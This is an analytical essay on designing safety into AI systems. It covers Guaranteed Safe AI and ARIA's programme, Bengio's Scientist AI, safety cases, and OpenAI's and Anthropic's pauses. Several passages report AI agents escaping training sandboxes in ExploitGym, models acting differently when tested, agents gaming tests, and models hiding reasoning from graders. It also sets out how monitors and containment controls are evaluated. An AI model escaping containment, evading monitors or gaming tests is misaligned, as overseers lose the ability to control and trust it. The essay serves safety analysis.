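Training that hides a model's small faults is dangerous because it leaves their cause in place. Chemical engineers try to deal with causes while a plant is still being designed. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, became the best-known advocate of this after a pipe gave way at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in June 1974. A cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Kletz, who called one of his lectures "What you don't have, can't leak", asked why the works held so much cyclohexane, not just how to build stronger pipes. Only a small fraction of it reacted each time it passed through the reactors, so the operators had to keep a huge amount in circulation. A more efficient reaction would have needed much less.

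Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design. An engineer can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a harmless one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. Guards and alarms come second, because they can break and people can switch them off. The pesticide plant at Bhopal was storing about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous intermediate product. The equipment that should have contained a leak was switched off, under repair or too small. Kletz pointed out that storing the poison was convenient but not essential.

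Designers can remove only the hazards they know about. By the standards of 1930, CFCs were an inherently safer design, because they replaced refrigerants that burned or poisoned people.

### Does early design pay?

Software's hazards are harder to see on a drawing because software doesn't leak or burn. Nancy Leveson, who drew lessons for programmers from steam boilers, illustrates them by retelling one of Kletz's cases. Engineers had programmed a computer that controlled a chemical reactor to leave everything as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day, when the computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it left the water at a trickle, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

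The people who wrote the rule had not thought about what it would do at that moment. The program had no bug, and no part had failed except perhaps the gearbox. Leveson therefore argues that software developers should start from hazards. They should list the losses they can't accept, work out which states of the whole system could lead to them, and use those states to decide what the software must never do. Checking a program against its specification comes later and can't make up for a specification that overlooks a hazard.

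In *The Contribution of Design to Accidents* (2007), Kinnersley and Roelen traced about half of the aircraft accidents and nuclear incidents they reviewed to a root cause in design. This supports early attention to safety. But investigators look for causes after they know what happened, and in hindsight almost any accident suggests a design that would have prevented it. We can't tell from the figure how many of those causes a careful designer could have foreseen.

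The economic case for early design is weaker than many engineers believe. Software textbooks often claim that a fault costs up to a hundred times as much to fix after release as at the start. Menzies and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), using records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, and found that late repairs did not consistently or substantially take longer than early ones. The teams all used the same disciplined method, which may have kept late repairs quick, but the result still counts against Vykhrest's claim that adding safety late is "exponentially costlier".

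However, Menzies and colleagues measured only working time, and a late repair also leaves more time for a fault to do harm. The engineers at the chemical plant could probably have rewritten their faulty rule in an afternoon, before or after the accident. Early design is most valuable where the harm done before the repair is large or permanent, which is the situation claim B describes.

### A safe part in an unsafe system

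Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had already worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that safety is a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model classifies things.) They think AI developers have failed to learn this from earlier disasters. A good score on a safety or alignment test describes one component and can't establish what will happen when people use it.

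One example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, but they used past medical spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Testing it more thoroughly against the spending data would not have revealed the problem.

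Kroll and colleagues say the best remedy is to design a system so that the hazard doesn't exist, and that AI research neglects this. They class filters, guardrails and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as additions to a technology that people have already chosen. But they also say that safety can never be solved and takes continual effort and repair, and they reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future AI. Their argument therefore supports designing for safety early, but not demanding that the design be complete. The sandbox through which Claude reached real companies is a good example, because a misunderstanding between two organisations had left it open.

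Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published little research on safety by design between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published in that period. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, nineteen were about understanding how neural networks work internally, and only two were about safety by design, which Delaney and colleagues defined as alternatives to today's training methods that might be fundamentally safer. The count is now old and leaves out unpublished work, but Delaney and colleagues expected little change because research on safety by design wouldn't make the companies' existing products more useful.

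### A proof for a water tank

The most ambitious proposal for a safer design is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

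For example, the specification for a controller that fills a water tank might be that the level always stays below 10 metres. The world model might be that the level can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute when the inlet valve is open, that it can't rise when the valve is shut, and that the gauge may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. Each minute the controller reads the gauge, and it shuts the valve if the reading is 9 metres or more.

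To prove this safe, it's enough to show that a level below 9.7 metres will still be below 9.7 a minute later. If the reading is under 9, the true level is under 9.2, so it can't reach 9.7 in a minute. If the reading is 9 or more, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. A tank that starts below 9.7 metres will therefore stay below it forever. Engineers call a statement like this a certificate, which can be hard to find but is easy to check.

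Now suppose the valve takes an extra minute to close. The level could be just under 9.2 metres when the controller last decides to leave the valve open, and two more minutes of filling could raise it to almost 10.2. The proof then fails, so the designer can find the problem before any water spills. Lowering the threshold to 8.7 metres reduces the highest possible level to 9.9 and makes the design safe again.

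The controller might be a neural network that nobody understands, trained to pump when electricity is cheap. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the network if a simple backup controller takes over whenever the gauge reads 8.7 metres. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a similar arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup, with a certificate for the combination. The proposal is more practical than it first sounds because a proof doesn't always require understanding the AI.

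Each part of the scheme can still fail. The world model might leave out rain, a second pipe or a gauge that sticks. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a storage tank, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded. A proof that assumed an accurate gauge would have been valid but would not have prevented the explosion.

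The specification might leave out something people care about. If it required only that a town's water tank never overflow, a controller could pass by keeping the tank empty, which would leave the town without water. The verifier might contain an error, or the engineers might install a different program from the one they checked. Researchers reduce the risk of a faulty verifier by keeping it small enough for people to inspect. They can't do the same for the world model, because making it smaller means leaving things out, which makes it wrong.

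In all these cases, the remaining danger is that the proof's assumptions are wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo also relied on a wrong assumption. A proof is still valuable because it lets people see which assumptions to check. A proof about a tank needs only a few, but proving that an AI's answers about biology are harmless would require modeling what every reader might do with them.

### ARIA changes its plan

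In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to test this approach. Dalrymple, who directed it, hoped to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

AI progressed faster than the programme had expected. The programme had set aside £18 million to train AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that it would probably have chosen none of the teams competing for this work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency cancelled the competition and moved the money to the tools themselves. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and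 turned to cybersecurity.

The programme's political assumptions changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants to use AI to make the world harder to damage, by producing software and control systems that come with proofs. This is a considerable retreat from designing safety into AI, because a verified power grid would survive some attacks by a misaligned AI but wouldn't make the AI behave better.

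The new aim has a better record. An American military research programme called HACMS put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and attackers failed to break the verified parts in sustained tests. But verification took a lot of work. The developers of one of those parts, the operating-system core seL4, spent about 20 person-years proving about 8,700 lines of C code correct. At that rate, verifying 16,000 lines would take roughly 37 person-years. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a program of that size without human help, so AI can already write code much faster than people can prove it correct. She is betting that AI can speed up the proofs as well.

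Proofs are also harder to fake than tests. An agent that has to pass ten tests can write code that handles only those ten cases, whereas a proof must cover every case. The agent could still exploit a careless specification by proving something true but useless. Ammann expects people to put their effort into examining specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme aims to help them do this.

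The programme runs until the end of 2027 and much of its work is still under way. One early project, on supplying medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and is now testing its tools with companies. Ammann doesn't take for granted that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, an uncertainty that the proofs can't remove. This matters because how much help people get from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

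### A predictor with no aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, regards an AI's tendency to pursue goals as a hazard to be removed, in something like Kletz's sense. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's training creates goals that nobody specified. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then receive rewards for answers that have the right effect on raters. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

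Its training data would first go through a step called contextualisation. Suppose a thousand web pages say a certain diet cures cancer. A language model learns to produce more text like this. The contextualised data would record only that a thousand pages made the claim, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true. It would also have to explain why so many pages agree, and "they copied each other" might be a better explanation than "the diet works". Direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs would count as facts from the start.

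The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given some starting assumptions and all the data. It may predict what people will do after hearing an answer, but its developers must never reward it, or choose one version over another, based on the effects of its answers. This requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, rules out reinforcement learning from an answer's effects on the world, including the reader's approval.

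They illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at a time and is influenced by the predictor's own forecasts. Under their condition, the predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, which would favour one side. But it could push the number towards zero, which treats the sides alike. So the condition excludes many hidden goals but not all, and how many it excludes in the real world depends on symmetries that the paper doesn't analyse.

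Separate code, which people can inspect, controls whether the system releases each answer. This guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm, *H*, if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

The threshold α is hard to choose. If it is 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million, because the log-odds rise by about 1.1. It allows an answer that raises the chance from 30% to 40%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.44. A hundred answers that each add 0.1 would also pass, but together they would raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the risk from the whole deployment,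 and they have to assume that an honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

### How rare would a dangerous predictor be?

Even without a reward for scheming, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem about this is short:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly generated predictors are sorted into bands by how closely they match the right answers, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the upper limit on that chance rises to one, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

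Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. To help with an attack, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in answer after answer, keep those answers consistent with each other, and still be accurate enough elsewhere to do well in training. Very few possible patterns of error would meet all these conditions. They expect *C* to be modest because training does not reward causing harm, so it does not directly favour those patterns.

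This is a serious argument, but the limit on *C*, its most important number, is an assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once *C* is assumed to be limited. Training is very good at finding rare arrangements of weights, and nobody knows how often a disposition to scheme accompanies the features that training rewards. The bands help because they limit the comparison to predictors of similar accuracy. But researchers would still have to estimate *C* by trial and error, building small versions and looking for dangerous ones.

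Another worry is that the predictor's answers might leave out information it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to reason through statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, so people could inspect the steps. A misleading explanation would usually make those probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They admit that this doesn't help with knowledge the network can't express in words.

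The paper's guarantee also excludes honest mistakes, misuse, malicious instructions, several predictors acting together, and the safety of any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. The paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished method. It is closer to a design brief with a mathematical argument than to a design that an engineer could build now.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to turn Scientist AI into a working system. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on researchers, a Berlin office and computing power in Canada. LawZero says Scientist AI is still in development and expects it to provide guardrails for other companies' frontier models. The money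 should allow LawZero to test the theory's assumptions at a useful scale, but government funding is not evidence that the idea works.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Both proposals require people to define what the AI must not cause. It is easy to define "the tank overflows" but hard to define "the AI harms people", because almost anything an AI does in the world will hurt somebody a little, and nobody has thought of some of the worst outcomes. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition in which a powerful AI could find no loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

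Proponents of Scientist AI reply that the definition of harm, *H*, can be imperfect if the AI isn't searching for loopholes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the definition of success shapes the system, so the system can learn to exploit any gap in it. In Scientist AI, *H* affects only the guardrail. The predictor could also consider several meanings of a vague phrase and withhold an answer if any plausible meaning makes it dangerous. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI would exploit gaps in the definition, but even an honest guardrail will let through a harm that *H* doesn't cover.

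ARIA's approach starts with firewalls and parts of operating systems, for which people can write specifications, and then moves to harder cases. Its specifications can also cap the chance of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, much as LawZero's guardrail does. With this comparison, people don't have to define a good world. But doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a patient has chest pain, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

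Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a proof cannot settle that. Ammann treats this partly as a question for social science, and her programme funds work on how affected people could deliberate about specifications and combine their preferences.

### If the safer design is worse at the job

Delaney and colleagues expect demonstrably safe AI systems to be simpler and less capable than others, at least at first. A predictor without goals won't run a supply chain or spend a week repairing software, and companies earn money from agents that do this kind of work. If one developer accepts these limits and its competitors don't, the dangerous systems will still exist.

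Supporters have several answers. Delaney and colleagues note that customers might prefer a weaker system with a strong guarantee where failure is expensive, such as in power grids. With LawZero's guardrails, customers could keep a capable agent and have the predictor check its actions. ARIA's tools work with whichever frontier model is best at writing proofs, so they improve as models do.

The last two answers keep up with the frontier because they leave the frontier model unchanged. Kletz would have called them guards rather than inherently safer designs, because the hazard is still there. They may well be worth having, since Hugging Face's monitoring and the public software registry's scanner both stopped real damage. But people can remove a guard when it gets in the way, as OpenAI did in its ExploitGym runs. And unless a predictor is as capable as the agent it checks, the agent's plans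 may be too complicated for it to judge.

Building an agent from a predictor brings back some of the original danger. If code uses the predictor to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal, then carries out that action, the combination pursues a goal even though the predictor doesn't. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and want the code to be explicit and open to audit. Such an agent would still be less hazardous than a model whose goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in its weights, because auditors would know where the agent's goal came from.

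### Does the theory have to come first?

Ben Goertzel thought that starting with a theory was backwards. In his 2010 essay rejecting the "Scary Idea", he argued that people would come to understand the ethics of advanced AI by building early versions, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants. They would study how these systems thought and behaved, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then use the theory to decide whether to go further, and he accepted that it might decide to stop.

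Researchers have learned much of what they know about AI safety in roughly this way. Nobody worked out from first principles the exact form that sycophancy or evaluation awareness would take and then went looking for it. Older theory did predict the general problem of machines that win on points while defeating their makers' aims, as Wiener's war game shows, but it couldn't predict which models would do this or how often. Goertzel was also right that people need experience to tell whether a theory describes the systems they can build. His own list of early systems shows how hard it is to guess what those systems will be, since the first widely useful general AI turned out to be a text predictor.

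Goertzel's plan depends on people stopping to develop the theory before they build something that could do irreversible harm. Companies have built and studied early systems, but they have moved on to more capable ones without a theory that can predict how a model will behave. This doesn't refute Goertzel, since he was describing what people should do, but it does show that experiments alone don't make developers pause to learn from them.

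Neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel asks for a mathematical proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he would have accepted an AI that could do one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he complained that nobody knew how to achieve even that. They disagree mainly about how much people can learn from early systems before a critical try.

Barrett and Baum compare proving an AI's safety before launch with steering its goals afterwards. Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt favour steering, in which trainers would use reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. Because proof takes time, steering allows an earlier launch, which might appeal to a developer in a race, but it works only in a slow takeoff. Supporters of proof also fear that trainers would mistake good behaviour during training for safe goals in general.

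Developers today mostly shape an AI's behavior through training, including reinforcement learning, which is a form of reward and punishment. The fear that a trained AI might behave well only while being tested has partly come true, as some models behave differently when they think they are in a test. There is still no proof of safety that could replace this training.

Barrett and Baum leave open whether people need safety measures both before and after an AI is launched, or whether either kind is enough. Suppose each kind has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either is enough, people are unsafe only when both fail, which has a 4% chance. If people need both, they are unsafe when at least one fails, which has a 36% chance.

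Developers probably need to design in at least some safety before launch and add at least some through training. Barrett and Baum list openness to training among the properties that designers may have to build in beforehand, because an AI without it might resist attempts to change its goals. Trainers can't count on adding this openness later, since the AI could resist that training too.

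## Is there a workable course between tinkering and complete design?

Developers who design some safety into a model and train in the rest still have to decide when it is ready for the next step. Test pilots face the same question with a new airliner. Engineers first calculate how the wings should behave and check by shaking the aircraft on the ground. The pilots then fly a little faster each time, provided the last flight went as the engineers predicted. This lets them learn from experience while having good reasons to expect each flight to land safely.

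For AI, this means developers keep learning from each model but must show that a potentially dangerous step is acceptably safe before taking it. The more harm a failure could do, the stronger the evidence should be.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wanted companies to develop their safety rules by trial and error too, because he thought research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. Companies had already begun publishing if-then commitments, in which they state the safeguards they must have if their models reach a certain level of ability. He compared these to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software firm releases and then improves. Trial and error makes sense for rules whose failures people can survive. But a rule for halting a critical try has to work the first time a company needs it, and the company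 will have practised only on milder cases.

### How a safety case works

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

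Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement-learning run that teaches a model to write and run code. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During the next four weeks of training, the model will do no serious harm outside the training computers. |
| Argument | The model has no internet connection. If it finds one anyway, monitors will notice, and staff will stop the run before it can do much. |
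| Evidence | Earlier models attacked the sandbox for 500 hours, and engineers closed every hole they found. The monitors caught all 300 escape attempts that testers planted. In drills, staff stopped the run within 20 minutes. |
| Assumptions | The model won't become much better at breaking out than the models that attacked the sandbox. Planted attempts resemble real ones. Serious harm takes longer than 20 minutes. |

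The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and writing it down lets critics challenge that reasoning as well as the results. For instance, a critic could object that 300 planted attempts are too few to show a very low miss rate. Monitors that missed 1% of attempts would still catch all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test is fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred. Showing that they miss fewer than one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 planted attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attempt the testers had thought of.

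Writing down assumptions lets a developer notice when a safety case no longer holds. Suppose that in the second week the model does better on hacking tests than any model used to test the sandbox. Nothing has gone wrong, but an assumption is now false, so the developer should pause and test the sandbox again. Under ordinary trial and error, the developer would have no reason to stop yet. OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests in July 2026 after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and its agents found another way out within a day. Anyone writing a safety case for that restart would have had to explain why no weaknesses remained.

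### What OpenAI changed

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

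OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones, and restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also introduced a rule that if staff receive an alert of a likely breach of its most important security boundaries and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause whatever the model is doing. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

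OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complications.

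The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, and should limit how often a model can recognise that it is being tested, stopping work if it exceeds the limit. They should keep agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. They should also prevent automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

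By 18 November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and wider release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training system. As a model gains access to more of the world, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment.

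This is a large change from July, when the company relied on a sandbox it wrongly believed to be secure. The pauses slowed the company down, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It is harder to judge how demanding the reviews are, because a company can hold a review before every step and still approve every step.

### Anthropic's delay and its abandoned pledge

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so companies should slow down enough to build it safely but shouldn't stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company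 would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. Dozens of employees had moved to security, safeguards and alignment, and more than a hundred others were to follow.

Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

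Anthropic has also promised a measure that it had not yet put into practice, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

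A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and its October filing to investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. This seems about right. The delay was probably real, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for what would have happened without it.

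Nine months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn a stronger commitment, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay doesn't contradict this, since a company can choose to wait without having promised to. But a pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when the race is close, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to skip safety work.

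### Limits on how clever AI may become

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that there should be changing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the focus would be on whether monitors can still reliably detect unsafe behaviour.

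To place the thresholds, Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is calculated from the prediction error in pre-training:

perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is again the model's probability for the correct next fragment. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower figure. This has the advantage that developers already measure it, and it can't saturate in the way that an exam does when every model gets full marks.

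But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, whereas danger depends on what the model does. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at prediction. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face had been trained for persistence and teamwork, which a perplexity score might barely reflect. Developers would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests.

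### What engineers in other industries would expect

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers in established industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. Most AI versions argue only that a finished model is safe to release because testers haven't found it doing anything too dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions at every stage, and firing dead birds into it is just one of the checks.

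Testing alone can't establish that a system is safe enough when failures must be extremely rare, as in aviation. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about once in a billion hours of flight. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach that total. Engineers therefore also measure how often individual parts fail, design backups that don't share the same weaknesses, and calculate how often the parts and their backups would fail together.

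Some of the gaps that Feakins and colleagues identify would be easy to close. One published example of an AI safety case claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and gives evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. Other researchers suggest that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they may matter more for powerful systems, because staff who don't understand the system they are handling have more need of good habits. They also object to separate safety cases for separate phases such as pre-training, because decisions in one phase affect the others. OpenAI's September guidelines are open to this objection because they cover only reinforcement learning, but its November review process covers more of a model's life.

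Their deeper complaint is harder to answer with today's technology. Tests give only weak evidence of safety, but AI safety cases depend heavily on them, partly because developers can't calculate a model's behaviour from its design and so have little other evidence.

A safety case can also do harm if its purpose is to get a decision approved, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had treated it as a formality because they assumed an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe.

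Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases are bad for people's judgement and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue convincingly that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about what good practice requires, but the Nimrod's operators had decades of good practice to draw on and still ended up with a bad safety case. A company could reduce this danger by paying a second team to argue that the step is unsafe.

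### What could justify a step with no second try?

The easiest safety case to support is that a model isn't capable of the harm in question. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted a template for making this case about cyberattacks. If a model can't complete the simpler parts of an attack even with expert help, it probably can't carry out the whole attack. This argument fails as models improve, and by 2026 it no longer held for hacking.

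The developer can then argue that its controls would stop the model even if the model tried to do harm. The Institute has sketched this kind of case too. The great advantage of such a case is that nobody has to know the model's aims, but the developer must know how well the model can get round the controls. Once a model could defeat any controls its developer has, the developer would have to argue that the model wouldn't try to. That argument has the weakest evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and researchers can't yet read a model's aims from its weights.

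If a model is incapable or well contained, developers could recover from its failure, so the step isn't a critical try. The intermediate course is strongest here, because developers can keep learning while the stakes are limited. For a critical try, a developer would need good evidence about the aims of a system too powerful to contain, and no one has a method for getting it. A developer writing an honest safety case would have to admit that the main evidence was missing and, if they followed the rule, would stop there.

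Altman and Brockman of OpenAI say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The complaint is fair, because a developer who intends to stop under certain conditions should write them down beforehand, while it is still easy to be strict.

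### Who checks the case?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. All these people belong to the organisation that wants to go ahead. By contrast, neither the pilots of a new airliner nor its manufacturer's directors can certify it.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, which gave it evidence that outsiders could hardly have got from Anthropic's products. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its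 latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators but says they haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being frank in them. Someone independent would have to decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough.

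Existing laws do little of this:

- California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks by the time they release a new frontier model.
- The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to write a safety report before putting a model on the market.
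- New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it trains a model.

Under Amodei's proposal, frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no figures. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain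 liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. So far these are proposals in an essay, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

### What delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also argued that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian governments may get it first.

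We can roughly compare the benefits lost through delay with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, or 20 million a year. A six-week delay would then mean about 2.3 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 2.5 points. These are invented figures that ignore future generations, but they suggest that someone who takes the risk at all seriously should readily accept short delays, provided that developers use the time well, and should require a stronger case for long ones.

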